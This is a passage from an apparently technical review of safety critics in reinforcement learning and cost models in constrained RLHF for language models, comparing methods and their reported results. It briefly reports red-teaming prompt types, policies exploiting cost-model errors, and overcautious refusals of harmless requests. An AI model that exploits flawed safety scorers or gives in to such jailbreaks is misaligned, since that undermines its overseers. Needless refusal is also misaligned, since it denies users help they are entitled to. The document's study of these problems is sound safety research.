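A probability can't exceed 1, so an upper limit of about 140 doesn't constrain it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that the only value of ε_C they can guarantee in advance is 2, which raises the term to about 2,800.

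The conservative term lowers the bound as Δ grows, but with ε_C = 0.1, Δ would have to be about 1.4 to cancel this. If the critic's outputs lie between 0 and 1, Δ can be at most 1.1, because the estimated advantage can't exceed 1 and the true average is at least −0.1. Shrinking the updates doesn't help much either, because the KL limit would have to be about one billionth to bring the last term down to 0.05, and the policy would then hardly learn.

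Another theorem states that total failures grow no faster than the square root of the number of training steps if the limit χ tightens over time. Its proof starts from the same bound and depends on the same cancellation. The evidence for conservative safety critics is therefore experimental, as it was for SQRL, whose guarantee assumed an exact critic. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that failures still occur when the limit is zero and that the theory can't account precisely for the critic's early errors.

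### Does conservatism cost too much reward?

Raising the estimated risk of dangerous actions can also rule out safe ones. For example, conservative safety critics were safe but overcautious in the 2025 SRPL experiments.

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that part of the damage comes from conservative critics compressing the differences between risk estimates. Suppose two actions have risks of 0.1 and 0.3, and a conservative critic rates them 0.90 and 0.95. The critic ranks them correctly but shrinks the difference from 0.2 to 0.05, so the policy's update contains much less information about which way to move.

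Their Uncertain Safety Critic concentrates the conservative term where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. For a critic with a single parameter, the uncertainty score would be

u = g²/(Σgᵢ² + δ),

where g is the rate at which this prediction changes with the parameter, gᵢ is the same rate for each example in the training batch, and δ is now a small constant. Suppose g = 1 and δ = 1. If the batch contains 99 examples with gᵢ = 1, the score is 0.01. If no example in the batch depends on the parameter, the score is 1. The weight on the conservative term is log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average. It is therefore about 0.01 for a familiar, cheap action and 1.39 for an unfamiliar, costly one.

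As published, this term raises the predicted cost of the recorded action and lowers that of random alternatives in the same state. The loss function used by Bharadhwaj and colleagues instead lowers the predicted cost of recorded actions. The new term should make known dangers easier to distinguish from the alternatives, but it can also make untried actions look safer than they are. After each update, a refinement step moves the estimates for the most uncertain examples towards the critic's confident estimates for similar examples.

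The table gives average reward and cost per episode. The ordinary safety critic has no conservative term.

| Task (cost limit) | No constraint: reward / cost | Ordinary safety critic: reward / cost | Conservative safety critic: reward / cost | Uncertain Safety Critic: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
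| CarButton1 (5) | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 (5) | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5) | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The Uncertain Safety Critic earned more reward than the conservative critic on four of the six tasks and had a lower cost on five. Many of these differences are small relative to the variation between episodes or runs. On CarGoal2, for example, the costs were 5.05 ± 1.27 and 5.28 ± 1.44. The Uncertain Safety Critic exceeded the cost limit on four tasks, though only slightly on CarGoal2.

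Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer violations than the agent with no constraint. On CarButton1, the cost fell from 9.50 to 6.01, while the conservative critic lowered it further, to 5.57.

The table also gives little support to the original objection. The conservative critic earned more reward than the ordinary one on four of the six tasks and had a higher cost on four. On these tasks, deliberately overestimating risk didn't reliably make the agent more cautious.

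A separate measurement on CarGoal2 supports the argument about shape more directly. Bethell and colleagues compared the slopes of each critic's cost estimates with the true slopes, and found a mean squared error of 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 0.10 for their own. The conservative critic had the smallest error in the overall contrast between safe and unsafe areas, so it distinguishes hazards from open ground, but its slopes are a poor guide for the agent near the boundary.

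### Ensembles of critics

An ensemble is a group of critics that all predict the same quantity. Averaging their predictions reduces selection bias if their errors are independent. With five critics, the standard deviation in the opening example would fall from 0.03 to about 0.013, and the lowest of the twenty averages would be about 0.075 instead of 0.044. This would still be an underestimate, but it would be too high to pass the 0.05 threshold.

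The ensemble also shows how much its members disagree. Wu and colleagues train several safety critics on the same data from different starting weights and replace the cost estimate with an upper confidence bound:

Q_upper = mean + k × standard deviation.

Suppose two actions both have an average predicted risk of 0.05, but the critics' standard deviation is 0.005 for the first and 0.03 for the second. With k = 2, their upper bounds are 0.06 and 0.11, so the agent prefers the first action, for which the critics' predictions vary less. Unlike adding the same amount to every estimate, this correction can change which action has the lowest estimated risk. On the two example tasks, it turned the critic's underestimates into overestimates and improved compliance with the limit.

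Using an upper bound reduces the number of policies the agent can accept. If the budget is 5% and a policy's estimates average 4% with a standard deviation of 1%, its upper bound (the average plus two standard deviations) is 6%, so the agent rejects it even if the average is exactly right. With a standard deviation of 0.4%, the bound would be 4.8% and the policy would pass. Reducing the disagreement between estimates therefore lets the agent use more of its budget.

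Wu and colleagues reduce disagreement between the critics by stabilizing the policy. They add a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, like the one used to stabilize multiplier networks. The effective weight on cost then rises as soon as the average upper bound on cost exceeds the budget and falls as soon as the bound drops below it, so the policy oscillates less around the limit. New data then covers a narrower range of behaviour, so the critics learn that range well and disagree less.

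In experiments by Wu and colleagues, adding the penalty to the upper bound gave much smaller oscillations than the upper bound alone, and the cost during training moved closer to the limit over time. Across the benchmark tasks, they report that the agent's final performance was comparable to that of the best on-policy methods, with far fewer samples. They also tested the agent on a real automated bidding task, where the policy can't change during each long period of data collection.

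### Predicting the worst outcomes

Disagreement between critics measures uncertainty due to limited data. Even a perfectly known action can have variable results, though, and an average hides that variation. Earlier, one robot collided ten times on one trip in ten, while another collided once on every trip, and both had an expected cost of 1. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) separates them. It is the average cost over the worst share ε of outcomes:

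CVaR_ε = average cost in the worst ε of trips.

For the worst 10% of trips, the CVaR is 10 for the first robot and 1 for the second. For the worst 50%, it is 2 and 1, respectively. With ε = 100%, the CVaR is the ordinary average, so both robots score 1 again.

CVaR adds no information beyond the failure rate if each trip is scored only as 0 (safe) or 1 (failed). A robot that falls on 9.75% of its trips has a CVaR of 19.5% over the worst half of trips, which is its fall rate divided by 0.5. Limiting this CVaR to 5% is therefore the same as limiting the fall rate to 2.5%. CVaR is useful when some failures are much worse than others or when several failures can happen in one trip.

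To calculate CVaR, the agent needs a distributional critic, which predicts the range of possible costs. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, use a network that takes a number τ between 0 and 1 as an extra input and predicts the τ-quantile, the cost that a share τ of outcomes don't exceed. The network is trained on the usual bootstrapped labels, but its loss weights underestimates and overestimates differently. For τ = 0.9, a prediction that is too low counts nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the prediction settles near the cost that only 10% of outcomes exceed. Averaging the predictions for values of τ in the upper tail gives the CVaR.

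The policy's objective subtracts this estimate times a multiplier, λ, which is adjusted using the CVaR of recent episodes instead of the critic's prediction. Keswani and colleagues chose this to avoid a problem in WCSAC, an earlier method that also predicts the cost distribution but sets its multiplier from the critic. If that critic underestimates the worst outcomes early in training, the penalty stays too weak.

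Predicting rare outcomes amplifies the critic's errors. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in CVaR is at most the root mean squared error of the quantiles divided by √ε, where ε is the fraction of worst outcomes that CVaR averages over. The bound is 1.4 times the quantile error for the worst half of outcomes and 4.5 times for the worst 5%. Their result suggests tightening the cost limit by the size of the bound, but they keep the original limit in their experiments because they don't know the true quantile error and judge it to be small.

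The agent was tested on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and ε = 50%, so "worst outcomes" here means the worse half. Its average cost was within the limit in all ten tasks and the lowest in seven, counting one tie. Since any cost up to 25 was acceptable, return is the more useful comparison among the agents that met the limit, and this agent had the highest return among them in four tasks. On PointCircle1, a Lagrangian agent without a distributional critic did better on both measures, with a return of 69.6 and a cost of 4.0, compared with 46.7 and 19.2.

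Changing ε gives clearer evidence for the CVaR objective because the rest of the method stays the same. Lower values of ε reduced the cost during training with little loss of return. Setting ε to 100%, which uses the average cost, often left the agent around or above its limit. In a driving simulator with random traffic and a much stricter limit of 0.1, the agent had a lower cost than the other methods, but none of them met the limit.

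### Disagreement as a separate penalty

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) trains five safety critics, leaving out a random 20% of the examples for each critic in every update. It keeps the ordinary estimate of average cost and adds a separate penalty to the policy's update for disagreement among the critics. The penalty is derived from a 1900 formula for pricing financial options, but it simplifies to a constant multiplied by the standard deviation of the critics' predictions.

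BCPPO's default settings give the standard deviation a total weight of only about 0.002, whereas Wu and colleagues used k = 0.5 in their full method. The two agents scale their costs differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but BCPPO's penalty looks weak. The penalty also has no effect when the Lagrange multiplier is zero. On a task with a four-legged walking robot, the multiplier was positive in only 0.1% of the recorded updates, so the disagreement penalty can hardly explain the results there.

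Hou and colleagues compared BCPPO with six other methods on five tasks, with five training runs per method on each task, or 175 in total. They used an artificial cost that combines a small penalty for large actions with an occasional spike. In 18 runs, the final policy's average cost was within the limit, but its cost in the worst 5% of episodes was above it. CVaR is meant to reveal this gap. The measurement is rough because each policy had 20 test episodes, so the worst 5% was a single episode.

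No other method had both a higher average return and a lower CVaR than BCPPO on any task. A very cautious agent can meet this weak standard even with a poor return. On Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, BCPPO had a return of 773 and a CVaR of 0.013, while CPO had a return of 2,341 and a CVaR of 0.015. BCPPO was at least as good on both measures in 13 of the 30 comparisons, but the confidence intervals supported an advantage on both in only three.

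Removing the disagreement penalty had mixed effects. With the penalty, the method had a higher return on one task and a lower CVaR on another. It did better on both measures on a third task, where the runs varied widely. Hou and colleagues describe the penalty as a cautious bias that depends on the environment and does not guarantee safety.

### Unfamiliar states

Raising estimates or measuring disagreement helps in an unfamiliar state only if the critic's outputs show that the state is unfamiliar. Hou and colleagues tested this by deleting one region of the training data, retraining the critics, and measuring how often a randomly chosen example from the deleted region produced more disagreement than one from elsewhere. Deleting the region raised this rate by 10 to 17 percentage points compared with deleting the same amount of data at random. Disagreement therefore provides some information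 about missing data, but it doesn't reliably detect it.

Critics in an ensemble usually have the same structure and learn from the same examples, so they can make the same mistake. Suppose all of a robot's training data for crossing a bridge comes from dry days. On the first icy day, five critics might all predict a 1% risk because the bridge looks the same. The standard deviation is then zero, so the upper confidence bound is also 1%. A distributional critic has the same weakness, because it learned its range of outcomes only from dry days.

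*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) takes a stricter approach for agents that learn from fixed recordings. It trains the safety critic so that the average predicted cost of unsafe and unfamiliar state-action pairs is at least a chosen threshold. The policy then tends to stay close to the recorded behaviour. This suits an agent that can't collect new data, but an agent that learns by acting would also avoid safe actions that are unfamiliar, and so never learn that they are safe. The method also needs examples of unfamiliar pairs to train on, and the designer may not think to include situations such as an icy bridge.

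### Harms that nobody labelled

None of these corrections can make up for a harm that the cost omits. Suppose the robot's wheels crack the planks of the bridge, but the cost counts only falls. Every critic in an ensemble learns to predict zero cost for cracking a plank, so the average of their predictions and the disagreement between them are both zero. Every quantile of the predicted cost is also zero, and so is the CVaR. A conservative critic would raise its estimates for the actions the policy is most likely to take, whether or not they damage the bridge.

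Collecting more data of the same kind makes the error worse. Each crossing adds another zero-cost label for a damaged plank, so the critics' estimates settle more firmly on the wrong value. The estimate can improve only after someone notices the damage and adds it to the cost. The agent then needs relabeled recordings or new experience to learn from.

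## Cost models in language-model training

In language-model training, a cost model is a network that scores how harmful a whole response is. Developers have to train it on human judgments because no sensor can detect harm in a written answer the way a simulator can detect a robot's fall.

### How human feedback trains a language model

A language model is a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and its action is the next token, a word or part of a word. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages.

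Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on examples of good responses. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns scores that predict their choices. If two responses score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 73%. The loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made. In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains the language model to maximise

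r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where x is the prompt, y is the response and π_ref is the model from the first stage. The second term penalises the model for drifting away from π_ref. Without it, the quality of the responses tends to fall even as the reward model's scores rise.

A single reward model has to cover both helpfulness and harm. Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer, and one response answers in full while another refuses. The first is more helpful and the second is safer, so annotators who can give only one overall preference have to decide on their own how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

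### Separate labels and a fixed zero

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They first check each response against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm, and mark it safe only if none applies. They then rank pairs of responses twice, once on each criterion. Each prompt has 3 to 6 responses, which gives 3 to 15 pairs.

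Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the labels more consistent. Annotators agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers agreed with the annotators at least 90% of the time when the questions were separate, but less than 80% of the time with the single preference.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together train the cost model, C. If y₁ is the more harmful response of a pair and y₂ the less harmful, the loss is

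−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

where s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe.

The ranking term alone can't determine the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, because it depends only on the difference between two scores. Suppose y₁ is unsafe and y₂ is safe. Scores of 5 and 3 give a ranking loss of 0.13, and so do scores of 1 and −1. The label terms add 3.06 in the first case, where the safe response has a positive score, but only 0.63 in the second. Training therefore moves the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Each label term has the same form as a ranking term that compares the response with an imaginary one on the boundary, where the score is zero.

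A Lagrangian method needs the cost model's fixed zero to determine whether the policy is within its budget. On test data from the first round of training, the cost model put 95.6% of responses on the correct side of zero and ranked 74.5% of pairs of responses correctly. In the next two rounds, its accuracy on the safety labels was about 85%.

### From a score for the response to an update for each token

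Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, to at most 0 in the first round and −3 in the later ones.

The cost model scores only complete responses, so the last token receives the whole score. A safety critic predicts the final cost from the prompt and the text so far, and a reward critic does the same for the reward. If the predicted cost is −1 before a token and +2 after it, that token has a cost advantage of about 3, so training makes it less likely even if the harmful content comes several words later.

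The policy update uses the combined advantage

(A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).

With A_R = 2 and A_C = 1, the combined advantage (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ) is 0.5 at λ = 1 and −0.25 at λ = 3. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates at a similar size as λ grows, as in the PID controller of Stooke and colleagues.

Dai and colleagues also split the penalty for drift equally between reward and cost. If k is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) for a token, the combined signal is

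[(r − βk/2) − λ(c + βk/2)]/(1 + λ) = (r − λc)/(1 + λ) − βk/2.

The penalty for drift is therefore equally strong for every value of λ. The full loss also includes a supervised term on example responses, which helps preserve the model's general ability.

The multiplier follows the excess cost, on a logarithmic scale that keeps it positive:

log λ ← log λ + αλ(average cost − limit).

With λ = 1, α = 0.04, a limit of −3 and an average cost of −1, log λ rises by 0.08 and λ becomes about 1.08.

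The average cost in this update comes from the cost model, so within a round Safe RLHF has no independent check like the robot's count of real falls. If the cost model scores a harmful kind of answer as safe, the policy learns to give such answers and λ also falls.

Before the second and third rounds, researchers checked the latest model by red-teaming it, or attacking it with prompts designed to produce harmful answers. Some attacks asked the model to play a role or to list the advantages of something harmful. Others hid a harmful request among several instructions. In another type of failure, the model refused a question about murder weapons but then described some. Annotators labelled new responses from the latest model, and Dai and colleagues trained new reward and cost models before fine-tuning the language model again.

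### What Safe RLHF achieved in 2023

The Safe RLHF experiments started with Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses. Human labelers judged 53.1% of its responses to the evaluation prompts harmful. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, they judged 2.45% harmful.

Human judges also compared the models in pairs. The final model's Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses, was 364 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer the final model to Alpaca about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. When GPT-4 was the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

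These gains don't show the effect of the cost model alone, because the final model also had three rounds of new data and Alpaca was weak to begin with. In an experiment that comes closer to isolating that effect, Dai and colleagues collected a single overall preference for each pair of first-round responses and trained a model with ordinary RLHF. The model became considerably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

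The Safe RLHF team also tested seven fixed weights on cost (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100) in place of the multiplier. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than Safe RLHF's on both qualities. This doesn't rule out other fixed weights, because the team tried nothing between 2 and 5, and Spoor and colleagues found well-chosen fixed weights competitive on robot tasks.

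### Rare harms behind a safe average

As with robots, a limit on average cost can allow rare but severe harm. Suppose the limit is zero, and a model's responses have a cost of −1 in 99% of cases and +50 in the other 1%. The average is −0.49, so the model meets the limit.

HC-RLHF, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, adds a safety margin for sampling error. During training, it limits the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation. It then tests the finished model on prompts it has held back, and accepts the model only if

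average + t × (standard deviation)/√m ≤ 0,

where m is the number of test responses and t depends on the required confidence. With an average of −0.2, a standard deviation of 2 and 95% confidence, the bound is −0.04 for 400 responses, so the model passes. With 100 responses it is +0.13, and the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The developer can then keep the original model or collect more data.

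HC-RLHF's test limits the chance of accepting a model whose true average cost is too high, but a model that occasionally causes severe harm can still pass. If 10 of 1,000 test responses cost +50 and the rest cost −1, the upper bound on average cost is about −0.23 and the model passes. HC-RLHF also trains its cost model on rankings alone, without the label terms that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. Adding 3 to every score would leave the training loss unchanged but could turn a pass into a failure, so the confidence level applies to a limit with no precise meaning.

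Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, aims for a model whose cost is no higher than a reference model's at every quantile, from the best responses to the worst. Because that condition is hard to train on directly, the practical version requires

∫ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ,

where Q(q) is the q-quantile of the cost.

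This integral counts improvements but ignores quantiles that get worse. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0. The model with 1% terrible responses is better by 1 at 99% of the quantiles, so its integral is 0.99 and it would satisfy a requirement of κ = 0.5. The paper acknowledges that the measure alone doesn't guarantee the ideal condition.

RAD can also weight the quantiles. If all the weight is on the worst 1%, the same model scores zero and fails. A developer who wants protection against rare harm therefore needs to put most of the weight on the worst responses. Chittepu and colleagues report that RAD produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF with competitive helpfulness, and that it also performed better on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests.

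When a cost model is trained on rankings, its scores reflect how reliably people judge one response to be worse than another, rather than how much damage the response would do. Controlling the tail of the score distribution therefore may not control the most severe harm.

### A fixed penalty in place of the multiplier

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the oscillation of Lagrangian training as a known failure and recommends plotting the multiplier and the cost over time. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, avoid the problem by removing the multiplier update. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

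J_R − λ max(0, J_C),

where J_C is now the average cost minus the limit and λ is fixed.

The penalty applies only above the limit, so crossing more often raises the return until the policy reaches the limit. Beyond that, a large enough λ makes the penalty outweigh the gain. On the slippery bridge, any λ above 20.5 would single out the policy that uses the full 5% budget, which no fixed penalty per fall could do. The designer therefore needs a large enough weight, but not an exact one.

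Pandit and colleagues prove that the excess cost is at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. With R_max = 10 and ε = 0.1, λ would have to be at least 100. The proof works if rewards lie between 0 and R_max, but λ must be twice as large if they can be as low as −R_max. In practice, they choose a moderate λ by experiment and don't use R_max, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the trained model. One of their objections to Safe RLHF is that it offers no guarantee for individual responses, but they acknowledge that their own limit also applies to the average.

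In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, CS-RLHF had a win rate against Safe RLHF of 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. On 120 prompts designed to get around safety training, CS-RLHF's own cost model rated 106 of its responses safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. That cost model had also guided CS-RLHF's training, which may have biased the second result in its favor. CS-RLHF changes both the cost model and the penalty, so neither comparison shows whether the fixed penalty helped.

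### When the cost model is wrong

A language model can exploit a cost model's mistakes, just as a robot can pick actions whose danger its critic underestimates. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes the equivalent problem for rewards, where training favors responses that the reward model overrates. Pessimistic scores can reduce this but, like conservative safety critics, may reject good policies. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Liu, Wu and colleagues instead train the policy against the worst objective in a chosen range around the estimated one. This protects against errors within the range, but the designer has to know roughly how large the errors could be.

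A cost model that rates harmless responses as harmful encourages refusal. Refusing is an easy way to get a low score from the cost model, and only the reward model discourages it. Overcaution can also occur without a separate cost model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples of needlessly cautious responses from models trained with an ordinary reward model.

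Pandit and colleagues measured how often a Safe RLHF cost model marks acceptable responses as unsafe. They generated 1,000 responses with each method, scored them with both cost models and asked human experts to check the results.

| Source of the responses | Cost model | Marked safe | Confirmed safe by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 |
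| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 |

When the Safe RLHF cost model marked a response as safe, it was right more than 90% of the time. But it recognised at most 12% of the safe responses from the Safe RLHF model and 26% of those from CS-RLHF. One response it marked as unsafe advised a writer to call a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the cost model reacts to words such as "lockpick" rather than to what the response means.

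These figures are hard to reconcile with the roughly 85% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured on their own test data. The prompts and labelling rules differ, which may explain part of the gap. The CS-RLHF cost model also had an advantage because it was trained on 2,500 responses labelled under the same rules as the test. But it also agreed with people far more often than the Safe RLHF cost model did on XSTest, an outside collection of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous.

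Human judges measured refusal more directly on the same benchmark. They credited the Safe RLHF language model with 221 appropriate answers to innocent prompts and 179 appropriate refusals, compared with 225 and 191 for CS-RLHF. The Safe RLHF model answered innocent prompts almost as often as CS-RLHF, even though its cost model rated most of those answers unsafe. One possible reason is that training depends on which responses have a lower cost, so a cost model that scores everything too high can still steer the policy toward safer responses.

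Pandit and colleagues blame the ranking loss for the false alarms. They argue that when a prompt has five responses, the cost model learns from 10 comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can push a safe response's cost above zero just because the others are even safer. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every pair includes the labels of both responses. The counting argument fails because five responses then produce 20 label terms, twice the number of comparisons.

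CS-RLHF's cost model is a classifier trained only on safety labels. Dai and colleagues found that using a classifier's output as the cost reduced harm much less than their combined loss did. Rankings show which of two unsafe responses is less bad, while a classifier may give both nearly the same score. CS-RLHF used different data and a different penalty, so the two results don't show which kind of cost model trains a safer policy.

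### Training without a separate network

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, call constrained RLHF expensive and often unstable. Many alternatives, including theirs, build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without reinforcement learning. DPO uses a property of the RLHF objective. For the best policy, the reward of a response equals

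β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so developers can put the log-ratio into the reward model's loss and train the language model directly.

SafeDPO adds safety by editing the comparisons. As *BSO* (2026) explains, if people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, SafeDPO swaps them so that the safe response counts as preferred. It also adds a margin to the loss when only one response is safe. *BSO* points out that this margin is a practical addition that doesn't follow from the constrained objective. SafeDPO trains only one model, but it still needs people to label which responses are unsafe.

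Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, keep the multiplier and train two models. They first use DPO to train a model π_r on helpfulness alone. They then train the final model π on comparisons of harm. If y₁ is the more harmful response, the loss simplifies to

−log σ((β/λ)[log(π_r(y₁)/π(y₁)) − log(π_r(y₂)/π(y₂))]).

The loss falls as π becomes less likely than π_r to give the harmful response. Suppose the true costs of the two responses differ by 1, with β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. The best policy then shifts the odds towards the safer response by a factor of e^(0.5/0.1) ≈ 148. If π_r was 10 times as likely to give the harmful response as the safer one, π is about 15 times as likely to give the safer one as the harmful one.

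Du and colleagues report clearly better results than SafeDPO, and attribute SafeDPO's weaker performance to inefficient learning about cost. A separate cost model is therefore not essential for training a safer language model, but a developer can also run one on new responses to monitor them or choose between them.

### Applying the trade-off at generation

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes LARA, which uses a cost model without retraining the language model. LARA generates several responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc, a selection method called Best-of-N.

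One method sets λ in advance using a small collection of prompts. For any λ, the best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the base model's probability for each response by exp((r − λc)/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. The policy's expected cost never increases as λ rises, so a binary search can find the λ at which the expected cost meets the limit.

Suppose the base model gives two responses equally often. Response A has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, while response B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With β = 1 and λ = 0, the adjusted policy gives A 73% of the time and its average cost is 0.46. At λ = 0.5, it gives both equally often and its average cost is zero. Best-of-N instead always picks the candidate with the top score. If both responses are among the candidates, it chooses A for any λ below 0.5 and B for any λ above it, which is the same kind of jump as at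 the fork.

With real prompts, the jumps happen at different values of λ and largely smooth one another out. In tests on Llama and Qwen models with about 3 billion parameters, the calibrated λ met the cost limit, but smaller values did not. If users' prompts differ from those used for calibration, λ may be wrong. Chittepu and colleagues suggest choosing a cautiously high value in that case, but they don't analyse how well this works.

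The comparison used 1,024 test prompts, with the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project as judges. For Llama, Best-of-N with LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which retrains the language model with a cost model and had been introduced three years earlier, had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, both with these judges and with GPT-4o-mini.

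GPT-4o-mini's ratings of Best-of-N, however, stayed nearly the same whether λ was zero, the calibrated value or much higher. Chittepu and colleagues found that its helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned judges, and argue that it was rating general quality. That is plausible, but the evidence for LARA's main control then depends on a cost model from the Safe RLHF project. Given the false alarms that Pandit and colleagues found, human ratings at several values of λ would be a better test.

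### What is known about deployed models

Published descriptions of commercial training give only partial information about cost models. Dai and colleagues note that reports on GPT-4 and on Anthropic's models describe using red-team prompts during RLHF. A developer can do this with a single reward model, so these descriptions don't show whether harm had its own network. They also cite Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, as an example of training with different models for different qualities and weights set by hand, which provides a separate safety score but no adjustable multiplier.

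These accounts describe models from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show how developers train the models they deploy in 2026. The experiments with Safe RLHF, HC-RLHF, CS-RLHF and LARA don't show this either, because they used much smaller models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

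## What the extra network costs in computation

A safety network for a small simulated robot adds a few thousand parameters. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, the same idea can add two more networks as large as the model. Each extra network takes up memory, and it may also need its own training passes, delay every action, and require more environment steps, labels and tuning runs.

### Small agents

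SRPL's steps-to-cost network is at the cheap end. Mani and colleagues give it the same structure as the policy, which in most cases has two hidden layers of 64 units. If we assume 60 sensor readings as inputs and 20 outputs, the number of parameters is

(60 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 20 + 20) = 9,364.

At 4 bytes each, these parameters take up about 37 kilobytes. Training usually needs three more numbers per parameter, one for the gradient and two for the optimiser's running averages, which brings the total to about 150 kilobytes. The 20 extra inputs also add 1,280 weights each to the policy and any critic that receives them.

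The training passes also take little computation. In the navigation tasks, SRPL worked best with batches of 5,000 states. One forward and backward pass over a batch of that size takes roughly 140 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in a fraction of a second.

An ordinary safety critic is about the same size as the policy or the reward critic, so adding one to an agent that has only those two increases the parameters by about half. Training time rises by less, because the agent also spends time in the simulator. *SHAPO* (2026) roughly illustrates this with a PID Lagrangian agent, adding an extra policy step to each update. The extra step lengthened each update from 4 to 5.5 seconds and increased the time for ten million training steps on PointGoal1 from 85 to 100 minutes.

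The paper attributes most of the training time to simulation, but its figures suggest that updates took nearly half. If the extra 15 minutes came entirely from slower updates, there were about 600 updates, and they took about 40 of the original 85 minutes. If a third of that time was spent on the safety critic, an agent without one would finish in about 72 minutes, so the critic would add just under 20%. This is an estimate because both agents in the comparison had a safety critic.

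Other published timings have the same limitation. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports 23.22 seconds per epoch with the ordinary multiplier update and 23.58 with its own, which shows only that a more elaborate rule for λ adds very little time. In *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark built on operations research problems, CPO, *CRPO*'s alternating method and a Lagrangian method took almost the same time to train. An off-policy Lagrangian agent took roughly twice as long, partly because it samples from a replay buffer and evaluates two critics. The choice between on-policy and off-policy training therefore affected run time far more than the choice of safety method.

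*SB-TRPO* (2025) comes closer to the right comparison by measuring update times for several methods. It concludes that training critics is time-consuming in every method that uses them. However, most of these methods also train a reward critic, so the result doesn't isolate the time added by the safety critic.

Other parts of the system can also greatly increase the computation needed for training. The power-grid agent of Zhang and colleagues uses a language model to suggest better actions when the agent chooses a poor switching move. Training needed about 16 GB of memory and 5 hours without the language model, and up to 80 GB and 35 hours with it, so the safety critic does not account for the increase.

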